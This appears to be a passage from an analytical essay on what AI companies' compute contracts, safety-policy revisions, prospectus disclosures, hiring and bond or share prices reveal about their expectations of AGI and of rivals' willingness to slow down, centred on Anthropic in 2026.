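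Manski concluded that choices alone are not enough, and recommended asking people for probabilities as well. In a later survey, he urged researchers to measure how expectations change after unexpected events. An evaluator already working inside an AI firm could ask its leaders every few months how likely each rival was to slow down, and ask again after an event such as the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders might still distort their answers, particularly if they expected rivals or regulators to see them. But comparing even a few private answers given before a major decision with the decision itself would show whether the firm acts on the expectations it reports.

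## Reading investment and compute contracts

Anthropic orders most of its computing power 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Each order is a bet on how much the firm will want by then, and a wrong bet loses money, which a wrong forecast in an interview usually doesn't. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was buying so little. Patel thought the firm should be buying trillions of dollars' worth if AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away.

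### Why Amodei did not order more

Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10bn. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if he did and revenue came to only $800bn, or the growth came a year late, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure when the revenue would follow, which he said might take one year, two, or at a stretch five (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). He also said that nobody could produce as much compute as Patel had in mind.

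He gave the example of a company that pays $100bn a year for compute and earns $150bn, using half the compute to serve customers and half for research. At that ratio, a modest order costing about $133bn supports revenue of $200bn, and a large one costing about $667bn supports $1,000bn. The large order costs about $533bn more and brings in $800bn more revenue if growth is fast, but no more if growth is slow.

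A risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about the average result, places the large order if it thinks fast growth is at least 67% likely, because 533 / 800 is about 0.67. If slow growth after a large order would also destroy the firm's existing business, worth $1,000bn, the firm stands to gain $267bn or lose $1,533bn, so it needs to be 85% sure of fast growth. If slow growth would destroy only half the business, the firm needs to be 79% sure.

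A modest order therefore shows only that the firm's belief in fast growth is below a threshold that depends on how much it would lose if it placed a large order and fast growth didn't come. If it would lose everything, a buyer who thought fast growth 80% likely would place the same modest order as one who thought it 10% likely. Patel complained that Amodei's view seemed compatible with trillions in revenue being ten years away. The purchases were compatible with that timeline, but that isn't evidence that Amodei privately believed it.

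In this argument, a firm goes bankrupt when it runs out of cash, even if its order would eventually be profitable. Suppose the large order runs for five years, at an extra cost of $2,667bn, and fast growth arrives one year late. The firm still earns an extra $3,200bn over the other four years and ends up $533bn ahead, if it can borrow enough to survive the first. Anthropic could not have covered that first-year shortfall. Even in September 2026, its cash, short-term investments and unused credit came to about $147bn (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A company with Google's profits could survive a longer delay, so it might order more while holding the same belief.

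Revenue then grew faster than the path Amodei had been afraid to rely on. Tenfold growth from January would have meant an annual rate of about $43bn in the third quarter, and the actual rate was about $68bn. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that a firm loses sales if capacity arrives late and pays for idle machines if demand does. Anthropic had too little capacity, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that it bought $5bn of short-term compute at much higher prices than in its long contracts. A firm that fears bankruptcy more than lost sales will order too little on purpose, and Amodei had said in February that he accepted that risk. The shortage therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had expected slow growth.

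### What each contract term reveals

In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus disclosed much more about its orders. As of the amended version of 2 November, the company had committed to spend $895.4bn, almost all on data centers and chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). How much we can infer from that total about Anthropic's expectations depends on the contracts' terms.

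A take-or-pay term obliges the buyer to pay a minimum even if it leaves the machines idle. On such terms, Anthropic owes at least $121.3bn to Google by July 2033 and $110bn to Amazon by April 2036. It also owes Microsoft at least $44.9bn by June 2033, though it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Among contract terms, take-or-pay is the closest to a costly signal, since a firm that doubted it would need the compute would rarely agree to one. But the firm may need the compute for something as ordinary as selling coding tools.

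Cancellation rights and options to expand make a big order much cheaper to place. The table applies them to the extra $533bn and leaves out the risk of bankruptcy.

| Terms of the large order | Loss if growth is slow | Chance of fast growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm owes all of it | $533bn | 67% |
| Firm can cancel half if growth is slow | $267bn | 50% |
| Firm pays $100bn for buildings now, and $433bn for chips only if growth is fast | $100bn | 27% |

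Anthropic's compute deals with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5bn. But in May, when the price was $1.25bn a month, either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Three months at that price comes to about $3.75bn, so Anthropic could have agreed to those terms without much confidence in any forecast for 2029.

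The third row resembles Anthropic's strategy. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) quotes the prospectus on securing data center space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). This approach makes sense for a firm that thinks fast growth is likely enough to prepare for but too uncertain to pay for in full.

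A firm often reveals more by using or declining a contract option than it did by signing the contract. According to an analyst's note by Patience, Anthropic is free to end a $34.9bn contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease. If Anthropic keeps the contract, it presumably still wants the capacity at that price, but if it leaves, it may want less compute or may have found a better supplier.

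The length of a contract is a poor measure of a firm's confidence. Some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements run for 20 years, and about half of the $895bn falls due between 2031 and 2045. But payments that distant don't deter firms much. A firm that expects trillions in revenue by 2030 also expects to pay a 2040 bill easily, and if its bet fails, it will be bankrupt before the bill is due. The payments a firm owes over the next two or three years are better evidence of its confidence.

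Prepayment would be even better evidence of a firm's expectations, because the firm can't escape it by going bankrupt. Anthropic has prepaid little. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482m on property and equipment, while the leases it had signed but not yet started reached $321.4bn. It pays most of that money only as suppliers deliver working capacity.

Supplier guarantees mainly reveal what lenders and suppliers think. Investors lent $34.5bn to buy chips for Anthropic to rent, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to absorb part of the loss on $30bn of it if Anthropic stopped paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that most of the debt Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest, while the rest of the loan, which it doesn't support, pays 8.5%. The supported lenders are also repaid first, which explains part of the gap. Anthropic owes the same rent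 with or without the guarantee.

Under a later deal worth $63bn, if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If $40bn were outstanding and the chips sold for $20bn, Broadcom would pay $9bn and the lenders would lose $11bn. Offering this guarantee is some evidence that Broadcom expects Anthropic to pay, but it is also a way to take sales from Nvidia, which supports some of its own customers in the same way.

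Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42bn to help with lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Accepting this clause is only weak evidence that Anthropic expects to meet the conditions, because the extra interest on the full sum would be about $1.7bn a year, or nine days of third-quarter revenue.

The assumed lifetime of a chip is harder still to interpret. Anthropic's leases from Broadcom run five years, which makes sense if a chip delivered in 2027 will still be worth its rent in 2032. For $100bn of chips, the annual cost is $20bn if they last five years and $33bn if they last three. A firm that expects AGI soon could prefer either short or long leases. It might want short ones if it expects AI to transform chip design and soon make today's chips obsolete, or long ones if it expects unlimited demand for AI workers to keep even old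 chips profitable.

### Separating orders from intentions

*AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate* (Chivers, October 2025) repeated a report that OpenAI had spent $500bn on infrastructure. The figure probably came from Stargate, a $500bn plan. OpenAI expected to share its costs with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. OpenAI spent $16.3bn on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which is about 3% of the reported sum.

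The next table arranges similar figures from the loosest to the firmest. They overlap, so they can't be added up.

| Kind of figure | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | Stargate, all partners | $500bn |
| Expected purchase with no fixed sum | Google chips for Anthropic, 2028–2031 | $125bn–$150bn |
| Signed, but with conditions or a right to leave | Part of Anthropic's $895bn | $213.8bn |
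| Signed minimum, used or not | Anthropic with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2bn |
| Due within 12 months | All Anthropic's commitments | $69.8bn |
| Already spent | Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026 | $9.9bn |

OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so outsiders can't sort its commitments in the same detail. An analyst who compares Anthropic's signed contracts with OpenAI's announcements may easily mistake a difference in disclosure for a difference in belief.

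Totals for a single firm should be compared with the same care. Reuters put Anthropic's commitments at $518bn in September, based on an early draft of the prospectus, and MarketWatch estimated $807bn in October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the two totals use different definitions and that the larger includes spending that may never happen. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much the firm's confidence grew over that month.

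The cloud companies' spending plans are larger than any AI laboratory's. In February, Amazon planned to spend $200bn in 2026 on data centers and other capital investment, while Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to spend up to $185bn and Meta up to $135bn. Google later announced plans to raise $80bn to help pay for its AI construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But a company can cut a yearly plan more easily than it can leave a signed contract. Amazon can also rent a data center to another customer if Anthropic fails, so it only needs to believe that someone will want the compute.

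Many of these sums reflect the same bet, so treating the laboratory, its landlord and its chip supplier as three independent believers in AI would count one decision three times. Anthropic's $110bn contract is about 19% of all unfilled orders at Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon has to build data centers to fulfill it. In the Lambda deal, Nvidia sells the chips, holds the lease on the building and owns part of Lambda, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*.

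### Whether the spending shows a belief in imminent AGI

The revenue that compute orders require is one test of the popular argument that companies wouldn't commit such sums unless they were convinced that AGI was close. The orders Anthropic has signed so far require rapid growth, but nothing like the trillions that Amodei expects from a country of geniuses. Excluding the next 12 months, its commitments through 2030 average about $116bn a year. At Amodei's ratio of compute to revenue, that requires about $174bn a year in sales, or 2.6 times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic grew by 47% in that quarter, and at that pace it would reach $174bn in less than eight months. It was projecting revenue of $190bn to $200bn for 2028, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*.

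Anthropic's orders have also grown about as fast as its sales. In the first half of 2026, its purchase commitments rose nearly fivefold and its leases that had not yet started rose more than sixfold, while its annualized revenue had risen about fivefold by May. Ordinary demand explains this growth well. Amodei's short timeline alone can't explain why orders jumped when they did, because he had already given it at Davos in January, before the jump.

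Customer demand explains the size of Anthropic's compute orders better than it explains how the company uses the compute. Of the $8.9bn Anthropic spent on compute in the first half, $2.4bn went to serving customers and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The $2.4bn supported $16.3bn in revenue, and customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. Anthropic could probably have earned more in the short term by moving compute from research to customers, and the fact that it didn't is better evidence of ambition than the size of its orders.

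But the ambition could come from fear of falling behind. Amodei told Patel that a lab that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. A firm can invest heavily in research because it expects an enormous breakthrough or because it expects to fall behind without steady improvement, and Anthropic apparently has both reasons.

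Cheap finance could also explain some of the spending. Lenders financed nearly $50bn of chips and data centers for a program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9bn a year. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that, besides the $42bn from Broadcom, Google may provide up to $20bn and Amazon $15bn. Credit has since become harder for smaller companies to get. The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal* reports that Nscale, which is due to supply Anthropic from West Virginia, had not yet found the money for its first building there. If cheap credit was driving the boom, orders should fall as it disappears, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Anthropic may be a poor test of this, because it raised about $81bn by selling shares in November.

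Finally, a firm may order more because others would bear part of the loss. In the order example, a firm worth $1,000bn had to be 85% sure of fast growth, assuming it would pay for the large order in full even if it failed. If its owners could leave the bill unpaid and lose only the business, they would need to be 79% sure, and owners of a firm worth $100bn would need to be 27% sure. A small laboratory with little to lose can therefore place a reckless-looking order without much faith in AGI, if lenders or suppliers allow it.

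The spending should barely change anyone's estimate of when Amodei expects AGI, because several explanations fit it about equally well. None of this shows that he doubts his own forecasts.

### Whether orders reveal what a firm expects of its rivals

What a firm expects other firms to do matters more for restraint. When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring substantially more benefit than spending $300bn, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but thought such a competitor might go bankrupt first.

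Suppose Patel is right, and a firm with a modest order would lose $500bn of its existing business if growth were fast and its rival had placed a large order. If the firm is certain that its rival has placed a large order, it needs to be only 67% sure of fast growth to do the same, compared with 85% if it is certain that the rival hasn't. If an outsider knows that the firm puts fast growth at 75% and sees it place the large order, the outsider can infer that the firm thinks its rival is at least 49% likely to do so too. The outsider can't work out this minimum without knowing the firm's estimate of fast growth.

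Anthropic enlarged its orders after Amodei's September essay. Between the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September and the filing of 2 November, its minimum commitment to Google rose from $111.1bn to $121.3bn, its minimum commitment to Microsoft from $31.4bn to $44.9bn, and the most it might pay SpaceX from $84.5bn to $120.5bn. Some of these changes may have been under negotiation before the essay, but Anthropic was still signing agreements with SpaceX in October.

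Anthropic's new compute orders are consistent with preparing for a race, but a firm that expected every laboratory to slow down would also want compute for its waiting customers, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean an end to training. Suppose an analyst thought Anthropic was 95% likely to enlarge its orders if it expected rivals to race, and 75% likely if it expected them to hold back. If the analyst had already thought it 70% likely that Anthropic expected a race, the new orders should raise that estimate only to about 75%.

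### How contracts make slowing down dearer

A contract can also change what a firm will do later, whatever its managers believed when they signed it. In the running example, a firm that races spends 0.5 on extra chips and staff. If all of this goes on compute under a take-or-pay contract, the firm pays the 0.5 even if it holds back. Its required belief then rises from 47.5% to 60% at a danger of 40%, and from 77% to 93% at a danger of 30%. If being the only firm to hold back would also leave it unable to pay its debts, and so with nothing, the required belief at 40% danger is 73%.

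The effect is worse when both firms sign take-or-pay contracts. If each firm needs 47.5% confidence without them, the required beliefs add up to 95%, just under the 100% at which small doubts can begin to undo restraint. With the contracts, the total is 120%. Because a prospectus is public, each firm can also see that its rival has become harder to persuade.

For now, this may matter less to Anthropic than its total commitments suggest. It runs its compute as a single pool, so it could use the machines from a paused training run to serve customers, many of whom want more capacity than they can get. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude had run into usage limits or capacity caps in the previous month. A pause in training could raise profits until a rival released a better model.

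That cushion will shrink if supply catches up with demand. Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103bn a year once everything is delivered, while its third-quarter revenue was $68bn annualized. The company warns that hardware may arrive before the sales to pay for it. A slowdown that reduced sales might then leave it with idle machines and could trigger the higher interest rate on its loans from Broadcom. Slowing down is therefore likely to cost Anthropic less while it is short of compute than after the new data centers open. A right to postpone deliveries whenever an industry-wide limit took effect would remove much of that added cost. A firm that paid extra for this right would also give its rivals better evidence of its intentions than another public endorsement of pacing would.

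## Reading board decisions, hiring and market prices

Compute contracts mostly reflect what a firm expects of its customers. A safety policy can reveal more about what the firm expects of its rivals, because the people who write it have to decide what the firm will do if a competitor is less careful.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they apply if a model has them. By 2025 all three had made some of their commitments conditional on what other developers did. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might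 depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the risk.

An escape clause takes almost no effort to write, so a firm that sees a 5% chance of a careless rival will include one as readily as a firm that sees a 95% chance. The clauses may still affect what rivals do, because a rival that reads them learns that others may respond to its carelessness by taking less care themselves. This is much like the threat of mutual racing that supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI weakened its version of this threat by promising that no adjustment would meaningfully raise the overall risk.

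Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed clauses of this kind. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic committed to in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
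| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until it at least matches their safety |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A firm in a coordination game would make the second commitment, since it restrains if the others do. But if "strong evidence" means 90% confidence and there are three independent rivals, Anthropic has to be about 97% sure that each will restrain. A firm in the running example that puts the danger at 40% needs to be only 78% sure of each.

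None of the three commitments requires a delay if Anthropic is level with a rival whose safety measures are weak or impossible to check. Two firms with the same policy could also wait indefinitely for evidence from each other. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and hopes developers will invest in safety measures that others can see.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

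According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that pledge with plans it would carry out regardless of what others did, recommendations for the whole industry that it wouldn't promise to follow alone, and the conditional commitments in the table.

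Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't call the risk low, but those results weren't enough to call it high. Second, the US government had turned away from safety and toward competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build.

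In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on rivals, arguing that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

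itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30bn in the same month, at a valuation of $380bn. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had reported that the company released a model under its third safety level without first fully defining the fourth, as it had promised to do in 2023. A company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. One reading of these events is that Anthropic drops promises when they become burdensome and uses its rivals as an excuse. The funding round is weak support for that, because Anthropic raises money so often that most policy changes would fall close to a round. The 2025 episode is better support, since it had little to do with competitors' conduct.

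Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge may reveal little about what it expected of its rivals. An unconditional pledge to pause leaves a firm worse off than a conditional one only if rivals race. In the running example, at a danger of 40%, a firm that keeps an unconditional pledge while its rival races gets 2.4 instead of 4.3, a loss of 1.9. Suppose that breaking the pledge loses the firm 0.3 in reputation and staff morale, and that the firm can see what its rival is doing. Dropping the pledge is worthwhile if the board thinks the rival is at least 16% likely to race, so even a board that was 80% confident of its rival's restraint would have dropped it.

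The decision is better evidence that Anthropic doubted it could lead by example. At the same level of danger, a rival that was sure Anthropic would pause would want to pause too, because its payoff would be 10 if both paused and 7.9 if it raced alone. If rivals believed the pledge, it could therefore have produced restraint by itself. Anthropic's directors may have thought that rivals saw less danger, didn't believe the pledge, or would race regardless. But the policy's unclear tests and unattainable safeguards were also reasons to rewrite it. If an analyst already thought it 60% likely that Anthropic expected rivals to race past a pause, and Anthropic was 90% likely to drop the pledge with that expectation and 60% likely without it, the analyst should raise the estimate to 69%.

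The new commitments are not much harder to drop than the old one. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The company had issued three more versions by the end of May.

### Which parts of a prospectus are informative

Anthropic's statements to investors carry more legal risk for the company. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Investors are unlikely to sue over a warning that was too pessimistic, so a company's lawyers have little reason to leave a danger out.

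This makes the most alarming part of Anthropic's filing, its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", weak evidence of what its directors believe. The board would have included the warning whether it put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 30%. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But few if any public companies had warned that their technology might cause human extinction, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

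Wang and Soni also found that risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's draft, and about 38 of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus. Musk, like Amodei, has put the chance of doom at 10% or more, so the difference in length probably reflects the two companies' lawyers and lines of business more than how frightened their leaders are.

Specific statements about the past are stronger evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed training a new model to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. Staff would know if that were false, and investors could sue, so the delay almost certainly happened. It was also costly, because Anthropic gets more than 80% of its revenue from models less than six months old, according to Yeni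 Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But a thief could hand the weights to a competitor, so a firm that cared only about beating its competitors might have accepted the same delay.

The difference between "may" and "has" also has some legal significance. In 2021 the federal appeals court for California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as a possibility when it has already come true. Anthropic warned that the wider AI industry may not adopt safety measures similar to its own, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Any careful company could write that, but a later filing stating that competitors had refused to adopt such measures would be real evidence of what Anthropic thinks of its rivals.

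On pacing, thezvi reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. That statement is more believable in a prospectus than in an essay, because investors could sue if Anthropic had secretly planned to slow down alone. But Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which gives it some legal protection if it does slow down alone.

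Anthropic also described a steady stream of overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic explained that the call to slow down applied to future models able to fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. A firm could have made either decision without any view about what its rivals would do.

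### Who could decide to slow down

Unlike the filing's warnings, its rules on control bind the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders will direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company told investors this structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

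Founders would want this protection from shareholders whether they planned to slow down, planned to race or simply liked being in charge. Musk kept firm control of SpaceX when it went public. The structure is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic's founders expect, but it can change how confident they need to be to pause. Suppose shareholders could punish a chief executive for pausing alone, lowering the value of that outcome from 2.4 to 1.4. At a danger of 40%, the required belief would rise from 47.5% to 58%. Protected founders would need only 47.5%, and rivals can learn of the protection from the prospectus.

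Protection from shareholders also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says that once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

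### The AGI clauses between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the arrival of AGI financial consequences. It defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Under the original terms, if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to the technology.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners (Microsoft, 2025). In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged (Willison, 2026). Two months later they scrapped the arrangement. OpenAI will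 now make capped payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

OpenAI may still have expected AGI before 2030 when it gave up the clause that would have let it stop paying. Suppose the payments would come to $10bn a year from 2027 through 2030, and that if AGI arrived in time, the panel would verify it at the end of 2027. The clause would then have saved OpenAI $30bn. If OpenAI thought this was 50% likely, it gave up $15bn on average, and if 10% likely, $3bn. In return it won the cap and the freedom to sell through any cloud company, which probably cleared the way for a $50bn arrangement with Amazon, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). If those gains were worth $20bn, OpenAI would have accepted the deal at any probability up to 67%.

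Microsoft's side is slightly more revealing. A person familiar with its position told The Irish Times that it "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause. OpenAI had already lost the power to trigger the clause alone, yet Microsoft still wanted it removed. Microsoft presumably saw some chance that the panel would verify AGI before 2030, or that the two companies would fight over whether it should, though with so much money at stake even a small chance would have been reason enough.

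In October, Microsoft won the right to pursue AGI independently, which is more relevant to restraint. Microsoft may never use that right, but if it does, Anthropic will have four rivals to worry about instead of three. At a danger of 40%, Anthropic would then need to be 83% sure of each rival, up from 78%.

### What people wrote before anyone sued

Lawsuits occasionally reveal private emails, which are better evidence of what a firm's leaders believe than carefully worded filings. Musk's case against OpenAI has made public emails its founders exchanged years before they fell out. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's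 leaders shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

These private statements about rivals are the evidence an outsider needs. Altman assumed that others would race to build AI, and he proposed that a more trustworthy team build it first. That is close to what Tan calls the saviour premium.

These documents are imperfect evidence, though. Altman was trying to interest Musk in a new project, so he had a reason to play up the threat from Google. Each side in a lawsuit also chooses which documents to put before the court, and these are about a decade old.

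In a 2025 deposition in the same case, Sutskever said that after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger, and it did not happen. It would have removed one rival, so the directors could have favored it without any confidence that Anthropic would hold back.

The subscribers' antitrust suit could eventually produce much more recent evidence. If it survives the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages about what the four companies expected of each other in September 2026. Executives know this and have presumably become more careful about what they write down.

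### What job postings reveal

Hiring is harder to do just for show, because a firm has to pay the people it hires. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March.

| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
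| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI was also advertising 21 jobs in chip development, about 3% of its openings. That implies roughly 700 openings in total, including about 200 in sales and 50 in research.

These numbers cover vacancies, not staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. Laboratories may also recruit their best-known researchers without advertising, which would make research look less important than it is.

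A company that expects AI to do most office work within two years could still have good reason to hire hundreds of salespeople, because they pay for themselves quickly. Suppose recruiting and training a salesperson costs $300,000, and the salesperson then brings in $50,000 a month more than their pay. The company breaks even after six months, so it should hire even if it is certain that AI will take over the job in two years. The advertisements are therefore evidence against a belief in automation within a few months, but hardly any evidence against a belief in the timelines that Amodei and Hassabis gave at Davos.

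Denain and Hutcheson take the jobs helping customers adopt AI as a sign that customers are struggling to make full use of what they buy. This fits Amodei's doubts about how soon revenue would follow the technology. The small share of research jobs is ambiguous, since a firm might advertise few of them because it expects AI to do the research or because it already has enough researchers.

None of this shows whether a firm expects its rivals to slow down. Anthropic would want salespeople whether all the firms raced or all paused and had to rely on revenue from existing models. Hiring for jobs that would be useful only under an industry-wide limit, such as verifying compliance with it, would be more informative.

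### What interest rates could reveal

Market prices have an advantage over the evidence discussed so far because thousands of people stake money on them every day. But prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may know little about what a firm's directors believe.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer savers higher rates. In the simplest version, the real rate equals people's impatience plus expected growth plus the yearly chance of extinction. If impatience is 1%, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. If investors put the chance of extinction at 10% over a decade, as Hubinger roughly does, that would add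 about one percentage point.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that a comparison of countries found real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. The argument that expecting extinction also raises rates is harder to trust. Someone who bets on rising rates because they expect the world to end can't enjoy the winnings, so they have to borrow and spend beforehand, and few large investors can do that with their clients' money. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more, which would push rates down.

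Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea by looking at US government bonds around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their current price, fell. Björkegren reports that the falls add up to 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of about 4.25%. Taken at face value, that means each release made investors think extreme outcomes or rapid growth *less* likely, while forecasters were predicting AGI sooner than before.

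Björkegren suspected that the choice of models mattered, since nearly all were closed (the developer keeps the weights secret). Adding more open models, whose weights anyone can download, gave 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about as much for open ones. Across all 47 releases, there was almost no effect.

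One explanation is that investors expect the gains from closed models to go to a few companies and the gains from open ones to spread through the economy. Another is that open models lead more firms to borrow and build their own systems. Model quality, changes in AGI forecasts and whether the developer was Chinese don't seem to explain the difference.

The movement in bond yields could also come from something other than AI. The 47 windows of 31 trading days each total 1,457 days, about twice as many as the period contained, so an average day fell within about two windows. Björkegren's statistical model allows for this overlap, but it assumes that the effects add up and that nothing else moving bond yields coincided with the releases. The rise around open models was also sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. Bond yields are therefore weak evidence of what investors think about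 AI, and even weaker evidence of what one laboratory expects from another.

### Share prices and the hydrogen bomb

Outsiders can use share prices to answer narrower questions. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which metal the United States was using as fuel in its new hydrogen bomb. This was a military secret, and his colleagues who knew wouldn't tell him. He looked up the companies that produced the likely metals, found that shares in one of them, Lithium Corporation of America, had risen sharply, and correctly concluded that the metal was lithium. RAND withdrew his paper and destroyed it.

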